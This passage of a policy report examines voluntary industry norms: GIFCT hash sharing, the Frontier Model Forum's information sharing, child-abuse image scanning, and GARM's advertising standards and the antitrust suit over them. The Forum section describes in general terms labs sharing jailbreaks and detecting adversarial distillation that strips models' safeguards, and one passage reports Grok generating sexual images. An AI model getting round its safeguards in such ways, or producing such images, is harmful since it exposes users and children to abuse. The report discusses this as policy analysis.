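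Outside audits are rare. Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy, assessed GIFCT's effect on human rights in 2021, and GIFCT has since commissioned an independent review of its incident procedures. Such reviews help with policy, but they don't replace sampling the database for wrong entries or following matches to see what members did. GIFCT also has an independent advisory committee of 18 experts from governments and civil society. Its chair, Jonathan Russell, wrote in the 2025 annual report that the committee was "unanimous in its call for more dynamic and collaborative exchanges" with GIFCT and its board, which suggests the advisers want a closer relationship than they have had.

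A group that controls a valuable resource can also keep out companies that want to follow the norm. GIFCT had turned TikTok away before admitting it in 2025, according to Wired. Two of the founders on the board, Meta and YouTube, compete with TikTok for the same viewers. That does not prove that they rejected it for commercial reasons, and TikTok's admission after X left the board does not show that X had been the obstacle. But while TikTok was outside, a very large video service and the other platforms could not use each other's hashes.

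X is now the large platform outside GIFCT. Tech Policy Press' *Platform Convergence and the Limits of Technical Solutions to Counter Online Hate* cites the political scientist Tamar Mitts's finding that extremist content often moves elsewhere after one platform bans the group behind it. If X removes less than GIFCT's members do, some of that content could end up there, and users could then copy it back to the members' services. But platforms outside GIFCT can still remove extremist content. The article reports that TamTam, a messaging app that isn't a member, removed more than a dozen extremist channels in late 2022. X's departure therefore shows that it has given up one way of finding terrorist material, not that it has stopped removing it.

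### The Frontier Model Forum

Frontier labs have no equivalent of the hash database, but the Frontier Model Forum comes closest. According to the Forum, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. These six companies were still its only members in June 2026, when its executive director, Chris Meserole, testified before a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. In his written testimony (Meserole 2026, in *The AI Security Landscape*), he said that all six were parties to the Forum's information-sharing agreement.

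According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the March 2025 agreement covers worrying capabilities, weaknesses in models such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards), and threats to models such as attempts to gain unauthorised access.

Before the agreement, the Frontier Model Forum had tried this on a smaller scale. It made sure that researchers at the other companies heard about several jailbreaks Anthropic had published and about OpenAI's reports on misuse. By February 2026, according to the Forum, members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the shared information to write guidance and build test data for prompts about biology and hacking that could have a legitimate or a harmful purpose.

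Companies that receive information may use it only for the nine purposes listed in the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). All nine concern safety or security, and they include testing models, repairing weaknesses, detecting attackers and preparing for incidents. A lab that learns of a flaw in a rival's model can check its own model for the same flaw, but it cannot use the information to make its product more competitive. This limit protects the company that shares, and it probably also helps companies comply with competition law, which restricts what rivals may tell one another.

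The exchange depends on trust much more than GIFCT's does. A hash has a standard form, so computers can compare it with millions of others, and it reveals little about the company that supplied it. A jailbreak shows how to get around a company's safeguards, and a report on a dangerous capability may show how advanced a lab's unreleased model is. The Frontier Model Forum warns that information sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear that sharing will lead to regulatory penalties, legal liability or a competitive disadvantage. Meserole also asked the government for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law.

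Outsiders know even less about the results than they do with GIFCT, which publishes the size and composition of its database. The Forum's updates of February and May 2026 described the first year as promising but did not give the number of reports shared, flaws fixed or attacks prevented, or a breakdown by company. The public therefore cannot tell whether one lab is supplying most of the information while another contributes almost nothing.

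### Attempts to copy models

Shared information about adversarial distillation has obvious commercial value. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Labs do it legitimately to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own products. In adversarial distillation, someone does it without permission by sending a model huge numbers of questions and training a rival model on the answers. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), this can reproduce a model's main capabilities without its safety measures.

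In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Forum to detect attempts by Chinese competitors to copy their models without authorization. The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying* relayed the report and added that US authorities put American labs' losses at billions of dollars a year. It is unclear how public the companies meant the arrangement to be. According to FDD (2026), a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, the three firms announced it, but Bloomberg's reporters, Ghaffary and Eastland (2026), attributed the information to people familiar with the matter.

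Sharing should help because a copier can spread its requests over many accounts and several labs. Each lab then sees only part of the pattern, and an account that one lab blocks can reappear at another. If the labs share information about suspicious accounts, they may recognise a copying campaign sooner. None of them has published evidence of how often this has worked.

The arrangement has a safety purpose. Meserole told Congress that foreign rivals could use distillation to speed up their own AI development, and that once someone openly releases a copied model, criminals can use it without safeguards. But the shared information also protects the labs' revenue from cheaper competitors. This commercial benefit gives labs a stronger reason to stay in the Forum than general safety research would, because its financial value is clear. It also gives competitors outside the Forum some grounds for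 suspicion, since a group of market leaders that pools information about a rival's customers or methods could harm fair competition, even if it calls the rival a security threat.

### What a lab would lose by leaving

A lab that left the Frontier Model Forum would stop receiving its members' private warnings about jailbreaks, attackers and attempts to copy models. It would lose access to material the Forum considers too sensitive to publish, and its say in the industry guidance that members write together. Leaving might also look bad to officials and the lab's own safety staff, but no lab has left yet, so nobody knows how they would react.

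A firm that left would also keep a good deal. It could still read much of the Forum's guidance, which is public. Meserole noted that many frontier developers also have their own voluntary channels to the US government, including the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models. The largest labs also have security teams that find many weaknesses without outside help.

The loss would probably vary a lot between labs. A lab with hundreds of millions of users is likely to see new attacks early and may give more information than it gets back. If so, it would lose the least by leaving, and its departure would hurt the others most. The size of the group also matters. If every member contributed equally and one left the six-member Forum, each remaining company would lose a fifth of the information it receives. In a group of 39, each would lose less than 3 per cent. The five-firm model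 understates the danger to a group as small as the Forum because it holds the member-only benefit constant as firms leave.

A lab that wanted to protect its secrets could stay in the Forum and share less. Meserole called the arrangement a voluntary side agreement, and nothing the Forum has published sets a minimum amount to share. The other members might notice fewer reports, but they could not easily tell whether the lab was holding back or had found nothing worth reporting. GIFCT's experience with unpaid contributions suggests that even an obvious shortfall may go unpunished for a long time.

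The Forum also plans to share information with non-members. In February 2026 it said it intended to pilot voluntary sharing with them, starting with other frontier labs, and in May it repeated the aim of including them. This makes sense for safety, because a jailbreak that six companies have fixed may still work on a seventh company's model. But if outsiders received the same warnings as members, a lab could leave the Forum and lose very little. The Forum could limit this problem by giving outsiders only urgent warnings and reserving its test data and detailed reports for members, but it has not announced how the pilot will work.

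Several important developers are outside the Forum, including Musk's xAI and the Chinese labs that make the strongest openly available models. Companies outside it can still make other promises, as xAI did when it joined Google, Meta and OpenAI in signing a voluntary safety accord at the White House in 2026, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). Chinese labs are unlikely to join the Forum while its members use it to detect copying by Chinese competitors. Whatever the Forum does to keep its six members together therefore has little direct effect on some of the rivals they worry about most.

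The Forum's bigger weakness as a way to protect safety testing is that companies receive its warnings for being members, not for testing. By contrast, a company that uses GIFCT's database by sharing hashes and checking uploads is also meeting its main obligation as a member. The Forum would still send warnings to a member that cut its testing from six weeks to one, unless the other members decided that it no longer met the entry conditions and removed it. As far as is publicly known, they have never removed a member.

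Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. If customers or insurers came to expect labs to pass such an audit, a lab that stopped testing would lose the benefit of passing, even if it left no group. By late September 2026, however, the planners had not said what the body could do to a lab that broke its rules.

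Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had not settled who would belong to the new safety body either. Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to face the first round of assessments, though the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough, according to 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language account of The Information's reporting. The three companies had first hoped to work with the US government, but the White House plan stalled after Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and Nvidia's, Jensen Huang, publicly opposed it. Some people in the industry worry that the new body will become a barrier to entry, especially for open-model developers. If the body starts on these terms, three of the Forum's six members will have accepted testing rules that Meta, also a member, does not yet have to follow.

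## Child-abuse image detection: voluntary scanning with a legal duty behind it

GIFCT's members look for terrorist material largely by choice. Many of the same platforms also look for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). US law requires a company to report CSAM that it learns of on its service but does not require it to search, so searching is an informal norm.

### What US law requires

Section 2258A of the US federal criminal code requires providers with actual knowledge of apparent child sexual abuse material (CSAM) to report it to the CyberTipline as soon as reasonably possible. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US non-profit, runs the CyberTipline and forwards reports to police in the US and abroad. More than 1,900 companies send it reports, according to *A new child safety gap in Europe* (2026) by Thorn, a California non-profit that builds detection software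 for platforms.

The same section limits the duty. It does not require a provider to monitor its users or the content of their communications, or to search, screen or scan for offences (U.S. Code, 2022). CustomsMobile's copy of the code still included this limit in January 2026.

| Step | Under US law |
|---|---|
| Searching uploads for abuse material | Voluntary |
| Reporting apparent abuse material once aware of it | Compulsory |
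| Reporting signs of an offence that someone is planning | Voluntary |
| Deciding what details to put in a report | Up to the provider |
| Keeping the reported content for a year | Compulsory |
| Sharing what it found with other platforms | Voluntary |

Congress strengthened the reporting duty in May 2024 with the *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024). The amendment history in Counsel Stack's *Reporting requirements of providers* lists the changes. Providers must now also report child sex trafficking and the online enticement of minors, and must keep reported content for a year instead of 90 days. For a provider with at least 100 million monthly users, the maximum fine for knowingly and willfully failing to report rose from $150,000 to $850,000 for a first violation and from $300,000 to $1 million for a repeat violation. Smaller providers face up to $600,000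 for a first violation and $850,000 for a repeat. Another amendment in December 2025 dealt only with the supplemental data that accompanies reports, and neither amendment created a duty to search.

Taken alone, these rules give a company some reason not to search. The duties to report and store material apply only to what a platform knows about, so a platform that searches thoroughly takes on more of them, along with the risk of a fine if it makes a mistake. Large platforms search anyway, perhaps because the material revolts users, staff and advertisers, or because the platforms fear a stricter law.

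### X and Thorn

Soon after buying Twitter in 2022, Musk called the removal of CSAM "Priority #1". The following spring, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory detected several dozen known abuse images on the platform, according to Catholic News Agency's *Twitter fails to block some child pornography*, relaying a Wall Street Journal report. Known images are the easiest to catch because a platform only has to compare hashes. Twitter appeared to fix the problem, but it also introduced new fees for the kind of access the researchers had used to find it. Outsiders can check a platform's handling of known CSAM far more easily than what GIFCT's members do with a match, but only if the platform lets them collect posts at a price they can afford.

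In 2024 X helped Thorn test a new detection product and then became a paying customer. An X representative told Canada's parliament that the partnership would "enhance our detection capability", according to a transcript on openparliament.ca.

X's arrangement with Thorn did not last long. In June 2025 NBC News reported that X had stopped paying Thorn's invoices and that Thorn had terminated the contract. Techdirt's *Musk's 'Priority #1' Disaster*, which is harshly critical of Musk, quotes the NBC report at length. According to Faithwire's *Inside the Fight Against Elon Musk's X* (2025), Thorn ended the contract after months of non-payment. X said it was moving toward using its own technology. Thorn declined to discuss the terms of the deal, citing legal sensitivities.

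NBC also looked at posts under hashtags that sellers use to advertise CSAM. Around the time of Musk's takeover, it had seen fewer than a dozen such posts an hour. By 2025, accounts that appeared automated were posting several times a minute, and some hashtags that NBC had identified in 2023 were still being used this way. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a watchdog group, followed up some of the accounts and hashtags and within minutes found accounts posting images of children it recognised from earlier cases.

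The end of the contract probably did not cause the increase in these posts, which had multiplied over a period that included X's time as a Thorn customer. Pailes Halai, who oversaw the contract at Thorn, told NBC that some of Thorn's software could address this kind of post, but that it was unclear how, or even whether, X had used it. If X barely used the software, losing it changed little, and X's real lapse was its earlier failure to use it, which was much harder to see than an unpaid bill.

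X's defection was to stop using and paying for a service that many other platforms use. It did not say that it would stop searching, and it promised a substitute. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *X continues to host CSAM content* that a New York Times experiment in September 2026 found users still sharing CSAM on X, including files that authorities had already flagged. Previously flagged files should be the easiest to block, so X's tools were missing some simple cases fifteen months after the Thorn contract ended. The experiment could not show how many files those tools had caught.

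### Who put pressure on X

Thorn was less patient with X than GIFCT's members had been. It could act without asking anyone else, and it had little to lose by dropping a client that didn't pay. But this penalty took a detection tool away from a platform that seemed to need one, so any harm fell mainly on the children in the images rather than on X.

Politicians and campaigners could only protest. Senator Marsha Blackburn had already written to X's chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, in April to express her "deep concern" (Office of Senator Blackburn, 2025). After the NBC report, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a campaign group, called on X to do more to detect and report the material (NCOSE, *X Must Confront Child Sexual Abuse Material on Platform*, 2025).

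The courts have more power, but only over the legal duty to report. Victims whose images had circulated on Twitter sued the company before it became X. In August 2025 a federal appeals court found that Section 230, the US law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post, made X immune from many of the victims' claims. But Bloomberg Law's *X Must Face Child Sex Abuse Reporting Claims, 9th Circuit Rules* (2025) reported that the court revived claims over the company's failure to report the material promptly to NCMEC. The Supreme Court declined in May 2026 to hear the victims' appeal against the rest of the ruling, according to Mealey's *High Court Won't Review Ruling Finding X Immune Under CDA* (2026). Victims can therefore sue a platform that finds CSAM and reports it late, but the ruling creates much less risk for a platform that never searches, so it does not protect voluntary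 scanning.

### Other platforms kept scanning

If X had set off a cascade, Thorn should have lost customers. According to Thorn's *2025 impact report*, more than 86 companies used its detection software in 2025, 43 per cent more than in 2024, which implies about 60 in 2024. The figure for the first half of 2026 was 86 (Thorn, *2026 mid-year update*, 2026), so growth had stopped but there was no large net loss. New customers could have offset a few departures, and the totals leave out platforms that use only their own tools.

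Thorn's customers did find fewer suspected CSAM files in 2026. Its software detected about 1.4 million in the first six months, compared with more than 5 million in all of 2025, so the pace fell to little more than half the 2025 rate. The software processed about 1.1 trillion files in those six months, and roughly one in every 780,000 was a suspected match. Thorn does not explain the decline. Customers may have uploaded a different mix of files, offenders may have moved to other services, or European companies may have scanned less after their legal permission expired in April.

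Platforms also cooperate directly through Lantern, a programme run by the Tech Coalition, an industry association for child safety. Companies use it to exchange signals about suspected offenders, which can be accounts, web addresses or patterns of behaviour. Unlike a hash, which identifies one file, a signal can help a company find a person who has approached a child on one service and then moves the conversation to another. Each company that receives a signal investigates its own service and decides what to do, much as GIFCT's members do with a match.

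In 2025 Lantern had 31 participants, 28 of them technology companies and three financial institutions, according to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern 2025 transparency report*. They have shared more than 2 million signals since the programme began, nearly half of them in 2025. The report also counts 23 participants that met the programme's engagement criteria, nearly double the number in 2024. These criteria are a better test of commitment than GIFCT's minimum dues, and about a quarter of Lantern's participants fell short of them, which the membership total alone doesn't show.

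More signals have not clearly led to more removals. Participants have taken over 350,000 actions against accounts, web addresses and content since launch. In 2025 they acted against 31,504 accounts, 27,646 addresses and 17,778 pieces of content, about 77,000 in total. If the Tech Coalition counted the same way throughout, participants took more than 270,000 of the actions before 2025, when they were sharing fewer signals a year. One large investigation could distort an early year, so the figures don't prove a decline, but they are a reason to be wary of treating the number of signals as a measure of protection.

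There is no sign in these figures that X's lapse spread to other companies. As with terrorist propaganda, X's rivals had little commercial reason to follow. Europe was a harder test, because companies that kept scanning there had to take a legal risk.

### When European law stopped allowing the scans

The EU's ePrivacy Directive bans the monitoring of private messages without users' consent. For about seven months in 2021, companies had no exception for detecting CSAM. Thorn reports that many companies kept scanning and accepted the legal risk but others stopped, and that the number of CSAM files from Europe that reached NCMEC fell by 58 per cent in a year. EU lawmakers then created a temporary exception for messaging services, which they later extended until 3 April 2026 (Council of the EU, *The Council gives the final green light*, 2024).

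They could not agree on what should follow. According to Thorn, the European Commission and the member states wanted to let companies look for new images and for grooming, in which an adult builds a relationship with a child in order to abuse them. The European Parliament wanted to limit scanning to known images. It backed a shorter and narrower extension on 11 March 2026, but talks with the member states failed. Later that month Parliament rejected the Commission's proposal by 311 votes to 228, with 92 abstentions, according to its *Child sexual abuse online* (2026), and the exception lapsed.

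Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap announced the next day that they would keep scanning. Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants will continue* reported that they also condemned the EU's "irresponsible failure" to give their tools a secure legal footing. Meister (2026) explained in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*, on the German digital-rights news site netzpolitik.org, that the firms relied on other legal grounds, such as the EU's Digital Services Act and their own terms of service.

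German police had warned of a drastic fall in tips, but in June they were still receiving more than 10,000 a month. The number had dropped slightly, but it often fluctuates, and the federal police said they could not establish a specific link to the lapse. Meister concludes that Europe never needed a law permitting voluntary scanning. The evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that tips to one country's police held up for about two months while four of the largest companies kept scanning. These totals would hardly change if dozens of small messaging services had stopped. The tips also include material from public posts, which the lapsed exception did not cover.

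The two gaps cannot be compared cleanly, because Thorn's 58 per cent covers files from all of Europe and Meister's figures cover tips in Germany. Still, conditions were better for the norm in 2026 than in 2021. Companies had seen lawmakers repair the 2021 gap, so they could reasonably expect the exception to return. The Digital Services Act, which did not exist in 2021, also gave them an alternative argument in court. The joint announcement probably helped too. A company that scans when its rivals have stopped is an obvious target for a privacy regulator, so each of the four had a reason to carry on only if the others did. By announcing on the same day that they would continue, they removed most of the doubt about what the others would do, as the two hunters could by promising each other to go after the stag.

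The norm they defended is in dispute. Only slightly more than half of the NCMEC reports that reached German police concerned anything criminal, according to Meister. Donata Vogtschmidt, a Left party member of the German parliament, argues that the rest intrude on the privacy of the minors whom scanning should protect. Thorn disagrees, but it sells detection tools and campaigned for the exception, so its figures and forecasts also deserve some caution, including its earlier forecast that new legislation would take 12 to 18 months.

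The gap lasted less than four months. The member states approved a new exception on 23 July 2026, according to CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* (2026), and it runs until 3 April 2028. In a significant concession to Parliament, the exception does not cover end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and the recipient can read. That leaves out services such as WhatsApp and Signal, as Foo reported for Reuters.

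Encryption also gives companies a respectable way to leave the norm. A service that encrypts all its messages end-to-end cannot read them, so it finds little abuse material and has little to report under US law. It can truthfully say it did this to protect users' privacy. Rivals would find it hard to accuse such a company of defecting, even though encryption may affect detection more than X's unpaid invoices did.

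### What AI companies promised

The European Commission says reports of newly created CSAM have risen more than 200-fold in three years, partly because of AI misuse (CADE, *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection*, 2026). Matching against a list of known hashes cannot catch new images, so AI companies have to keep their models from producing CSAM.

In April 2024 the non-profits Thorn and All Tech Is Human launched a set of commitments called Safety by Design. Participating companies promised to keep CSAM out of their training data, evaluate models for child safety before releasing them, and keep watching for abuse afterwards. They also undertook to address the risk of having lawful pictures of children and adult pornography in the same training set, because a model that has learned from both may be able to combine them.

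*Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), Thorn's annual report on the commitments, lists eleven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Invoke, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. All had promised to report progress regularly. Thorn let them answer a survey, point to reports they had already published, or both. Amazon and Microsoft pointed to existing reports, and neither has an entry in the findings on training data. Thorn did not check any of the answers.

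The answers on training data vary a good deal:

- Google said that it had found CSAM in datasets while preparing them in 2025, before training any model on them, and had reported it to NCMEC.
- Anthropic said that it was still setting up hash-matching for its training data. It had released no model that generates images, video or audio.
- Meta said that it filtered everything except datasets that people had fully reviewed or that came from platforms with evidence of good safeguards.
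- Mistral AI said that it had audited all its datasets, but would not disclose how accurate its filters were.
- Metaphysic, which makes video effects for film studios, said that its tool for detecting sexual content was about 95 per cent accurate and that its tools for estimating age were generally less accurate.

Google's answer is the most informative, because admitting that it found CSAM is some evidence that it looked. Anthropic's admission that a basic safeguard was unfinished is useful in a similar way, since a company that only wanted to look good would be unlikely to volunteer it.

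Thorn also compared what companies had done with what they had promised, but only for those that agreed to the comparison. On training data, it found no gap at Civitai, Invoke or Metaphysic. That is limited reassurance, because Civitai and Invoke don't train their own models and so had no training data to clean, while Metaphysic uses footage that its film-studio clients supply. The report has no verdict on training data for Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral AI, which train on data from much wider sources.

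No company is known to have withdrawn from Safety by Design, so the commitments have not yet faced an open defection like X's. Their gaps come from companies that never joined. The eleven signatories do not include xAI, any Chinese lab, or Black Forest Labs, which Mistral AI relies on for image generation. A customer who chose Mistral AI because it had signed could therefore be generating images with a model from a company outside the commitments.

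Staying out has not protected Musk's companies from lawsuits. In November 2026, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, over sexual images that xAI's chatbot Grok had generated (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*). The states allege that the company misled consumers about the safety of its products. A signatory that quietly broke its Safety by Design promises might face a similar claim, with the published promises as evidence against it.

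## Advertising standards and the legal limits on collective pressure

Thorn did not need anyone's agreement to end its contract with X. An advertiser that objects to a platform's content can also leave on its own, but one brand's budget is a small part of a large platform's revenue, and the brand's competitors can keep reaching the audience it gives up. Advertisers have more influence if they judge platforms by a shared standard and know that others are using it. GARM, the alliance that closed after X sued it, gave them that standard. X argued in court that GARM had also organised an illegal boycott.

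### How GARM worked

GARM began in response to a mosque shooting in Christchurch, New Zealand, which the gunman live-streamed on Facebook. Brands then found their advertisements next to harmful content. By 2024 GARM had more than 100 members, according to CNN. They included brands, the agencies that buy advertising space for them, and platforms that sell it.

At first each platform defined hate speech and terrorist content in its own way, so brands could not compare platforms. GARM's framework, published in 2020, listed eleven categories, including hate speech, terrorism, illegal drugs and online piracy. GARM added misinformation in 2022. For each category, the framework described a "floor", meaning content that no advertisement should support, and three levels of risk for content above it. Under terrorism, for example, propaganda fell below the floor, breaking news about an attack was medium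 risk, and educational content was low risk. A bank might accept both the news and the educational content, which a toy maker might avoid.

Platforms built these categories into the controls they offered advertisers, and each advertiser chose its own settings. Brands paid verification firms such as DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science to check where their advertisements appeared. GARM bought no advertising and could not fine anyone.

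GARM influenced the platforms by letting advertisers compare them. In September 2020 Facebook, YouTube and Twitter agreed to adopt common definitions of harmful content, two months after more than 1,000 advertisers paused spending on Facebook in a protest over hate speech. GARM then published the platforms' figures side by side, so a platform with poor results had to explain them to its advertisers. GARM said that the share of advertisements appearing next to harmful content fell from 6.1 per cent in 2020 to 1.7 per cent in 2023. Those figures relied heavily on the platforms' own reporting, and nobody knows how much of the fall would have happened without GARM.

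GARM also told advertisers what other advertisers thought. Around the time Musk bought Twitter, GARM surveyed its members, and more than 80 per cent of ad buyers called the change of owner a serious issue. Webster reported that the House Judiciary Committee's Republican majority argued such information let advertisers pull their campaigns "without losing out to their competitors". This kind of assurance makes cooperation possible in the hunters' game. Antitrust enforcers look for it because price-fixers also need to know what their rivals will do.

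### X rejoins, sues and settles

X's complaint said that at least 18 GARM members stopped advertising on Twitter in November and December 2022 and that dozens of others cut their spending substantially, according to MediaPost's *Judge Tosses Musk's WFA Ad Boycott Suit*. Techdirt's *Turns Out That Advertisers Not Wanting To Fund Neo-Nazi-Adjacent Content* quotes an email in which GARM's head, Rob Rakowitz, told an advertiser to ask Twitter about its progress and "make your own decisions". But the House committee published another email in which Rakowitz appeared to link GARM's work to Twitter's revenue falling 80 per cent below forecast.

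In July 2024, the month X rejoined GARM, the House committee's majority published a report accusing GARM of organising companies to cut off money from platforms and news outlets they disliked. The committee's investigation had already strained GARM before X sued in August. Rakowitz had told lawmakers that the investigation took up considerable working time, and GARM had hired outside lawyers to answer the committee's requests.

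X added more defendants to its lawsuit in February 2025. It dropped Unilever, after the two reached an agreement, and Twitch, Amazon's streaming service. Ten defendants remained besides the WFA, including Mars, CVS, Nestlé, Shell, Lego and Pinterest, which competes with X to sell advertising.

Judge Jane Boyle dismissed the suit on 26 March 2026. Her court had no jurisdiction over Ørsted, the Danish energy company, or some brands' foreign divisions, so X could in theory sue them elsewhere. She dismissed the claims against the WFA and the other defendants "with prejudice", which means X cannot bring them again.

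Boyle refused X another chance to rewrite its complaint, but she did not deny it the right to appeal. The complaint already ran to 165 paragraphs, she wrote in a passage Techdirt quotes, and "the very nature of the alleged conspiracy does not state an antitrust claim". The Next Web's *Judge throws out Musk’s advertising boycott lawsuit against X’s former sponsors* wrongly reported that she had also denied X the right to appeal, probably because of confusion over this passage. A trial judge cannot stop the losing side from appealing a final judgment, and X filed its notice of appeal in April, according to MediaPost's *Musk Appeals Dismissal Of Ad Boycott Suit Against WFA, Others*.

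The WFA settled on 29 July. Apart from its promise not to revive GARM, the terms are secret, and the WFA would not comment on what the deal meant for the ten advertisers, according to MediaPost's *WFA, X Settle GARM Suit*. X continued its case against the advertisers. MediaPost's *DOJ Backs Musk Push To Revive Case Against Advertisers* (2026) reported that the Justice Department took X's side in August. By early November, Mars, CVS, Nestlé and other brands had responded that X sued only because it had lost customers to competitors, according to Law360's *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To Revive X's Ad Boycott Suit*.

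### What the judge decided

*Antitrust Standing Room Only*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, explains that a company suing under US antitrust law must show a loss that is, in the Supreme Court's words, "of the type the antitrust laws were intended to prevent". The test comes from a 1977 case in which Brunswick, a bowling equipment maker, had taken over failing bowling alleys. A rival alley complained that it would have earned more had they closed. The Court rejected the claim because the rival had lost money from increased competition, which antitrust law exists to protect.

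Boyle considered two ways the alleged boycott might have harmed competition and found neither in X's complaint. First, the advertisers might have been acting for a rival platform that wanted X excluded. She contrasted the case with an earlier one in which a health network excluded a hospital to win the business of a larger competitor. X had not alleged that Pinterest or anyone else asked for the boycott. Second, the advertisers might have tried to stop X from selling to other customers, but Boyle wrote that they "merely decided that they would not buy from X". Simpson Thacher (2026), the law firm for one of the defendants, quotes her as writing that "customers collectively chose X’s competitors over X".

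Boyle's reasoning has critics with no stake in X's business. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Urges Fifth Circuit to Clarify Antitrust Injury Doctrine* supports neither side, but argues that Boyle merged the question of whether the boycott reduced competition with the question of whether X's loss came from any such reduction. The institute thinks X has a good case on the second question, since powerful buyers that jointly refuse to buy harm the seller directly. Yun (2026) makes a related point in *Brief for Amicus Curiae, Professor John Yun in Support of Appellant*, arguing that when members of a trade association bargain together, the harm falls on whoever they are bargaining with, even if no competitor of the victim is involved.

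That objection seems right about joint bargaining in general. Ten supermarkets that agree to stop buying from a dairy until it cuts its prices harm the dairy, even if no rival dairy is involved. Whether the objection saves X's case depends on whether the advertisers agreed to anything, which no court has decided. X told Boyle that GARM's rules required members' "advance assent" to joint action, according to MLex's *X Corp. says advertisers can't dodge US group boycott claims* (2025). The defendants replied that each had made its own advertising decisions. Boyle did not need to settle the dispute, because she ruled that X would lose even if its account was true.

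The victory therefore gave any successor to GARM little protection, and it came too late for GARM itself. An appeals court might reverse it, and it left open whether brands may coordinate in this way. A successor would also face the same financial risk. US antitrust plaintiffs can recover three times their losses, and each member of a conspiracy can be liable for the whole sum. If X proved a loss of $2 billion, the defendants would owe $6 billion, and even a 1 per cent chance of that outcome would be an expected cost of $60 million. By July 2026, the WFA gave up little by promising never to revive GARM, which it had already abandoned two years earlier.

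### When a joint refusal is illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A firm acting alone may generally refuse to deal with anyone it chooses, so courts in group boycott cases first ask whether the firms agreed. If they did, courts either condemn the agreement outright as illegal "per se", without hearing any defence of its purpose, or apply the "rule of reason", weighing its harm to competition against its benefits.

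*Fashion Originators' Guild of America v. FTC* (1941) is the classic example of outright condemnation, and it concerned an informal norm. American law did not protect dress designs, so the Guild's members, who made dresses and fabrics, agreed not to sell to any shop that stocked copies. More than 12,000 retailers agreed to cooperate. The Guild sent shoppers to inspect stores, held hearings, kept a list of offenders and fined members who sold to them. In 1936 its members sold more than 60 per cent of women's garments that wholesaled at $10.75 or more, so a blacklisted shop lost much of its stock. The Guild wanted to show that its actions were reasonable because copying was wrong, but the Supreme Court held that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer agency, had been right not to hear that evidence. The Court wrote that even if copying were illegal, that would not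 justify firms combining to punish it.

Later cases narrowed the rule. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), a buying cooperative had expelled a member without a hearing. The Supreme Court would not condemn this automatically unless the cooperative had market power or controlled something that members needed to compete. A year later, in *Indiana Federation of Dentists*, it said that courts had generally limited automatic condemnation to cases where powerful firms boycott suppliers or customers to discourage them from dealing with a competitor. The dentists had refused to send X-rays to insurers, saying that insurers might misread them and endanger patients. The Court weighed the effects and still ruled against the dentists, because it did not accept that withholding information from insurers made patients better off.

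The case against GARM is weaker than the case against the Guild. The Guild punished shops to hurt its members' rivals, the copyists. Mars and Lego do not compete with X, and GARM had no blacklist that brands had to obey. According to Ars Technica's *Is it illegal to not buy ads on X*, Walter Olson, a legal commentator at the libertarian Cato Institute, said "the least silly way" to put X's theory was that advertisers had combined to force X to improve its product, much as buyers might combine to force better terms.

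Motive also matters, because the First Amendment protects some boycotts. In 1982 the Supreme Court protected Black residents of a Mississippi county who had boycotted white merchants to demand equal treatment. In 1990 it denied that protection to lawyers who had refused court-appointed cases until the city paid them more. Advertisers who leave a platform over hate speech have both a moral and a commercial reason, and Boyle did not need to decide which reason counts. The Cato Institute's *Judge Tosses Musk's Antitrust Suit Against Departing X Advertisers* notes that courts have not settled how far the First Amendment limits government agencies that join campaigns against such boycotts.

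### Advertisers after GARM

Government agencies had joined the campaign by then. In June 2025 the FTC allowed the advertising group Omnicom to buy its rival Interpublic on conditions, which it made final that September. Omnicom may not agree with others to steer advertising away from publishers because of their political or ideological views, so it cannot offer all its clients a shared list of publishers to avoid on those grounds. Each client may still tell Omnicom where its own advertisements should not run. NewsGuard, which rates news sites for reliability, sued the FTC in February 2026, arguing that the order's final wording kept Omnicom from using NewsGuard's ratings.

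The FTC also investigated Media Matters, a left-leaning watchdog that had reported on advertisements next to pro-Nazi posts on X. That investigation has fared poorly in court, according to the Cato Institute. In a separate case about news outlets that had cooperated against misinformation, the Justice Department argued that antitrust law protects "competition in information quality" (Bloomberg Law, *DOJ Backs RFK Jr.’s Anti-Vaccine Group Case Against News Outlets*, 2025). Under that theory, firms that agree on what counts as harmful content could be limiting competition even if prices don't change.

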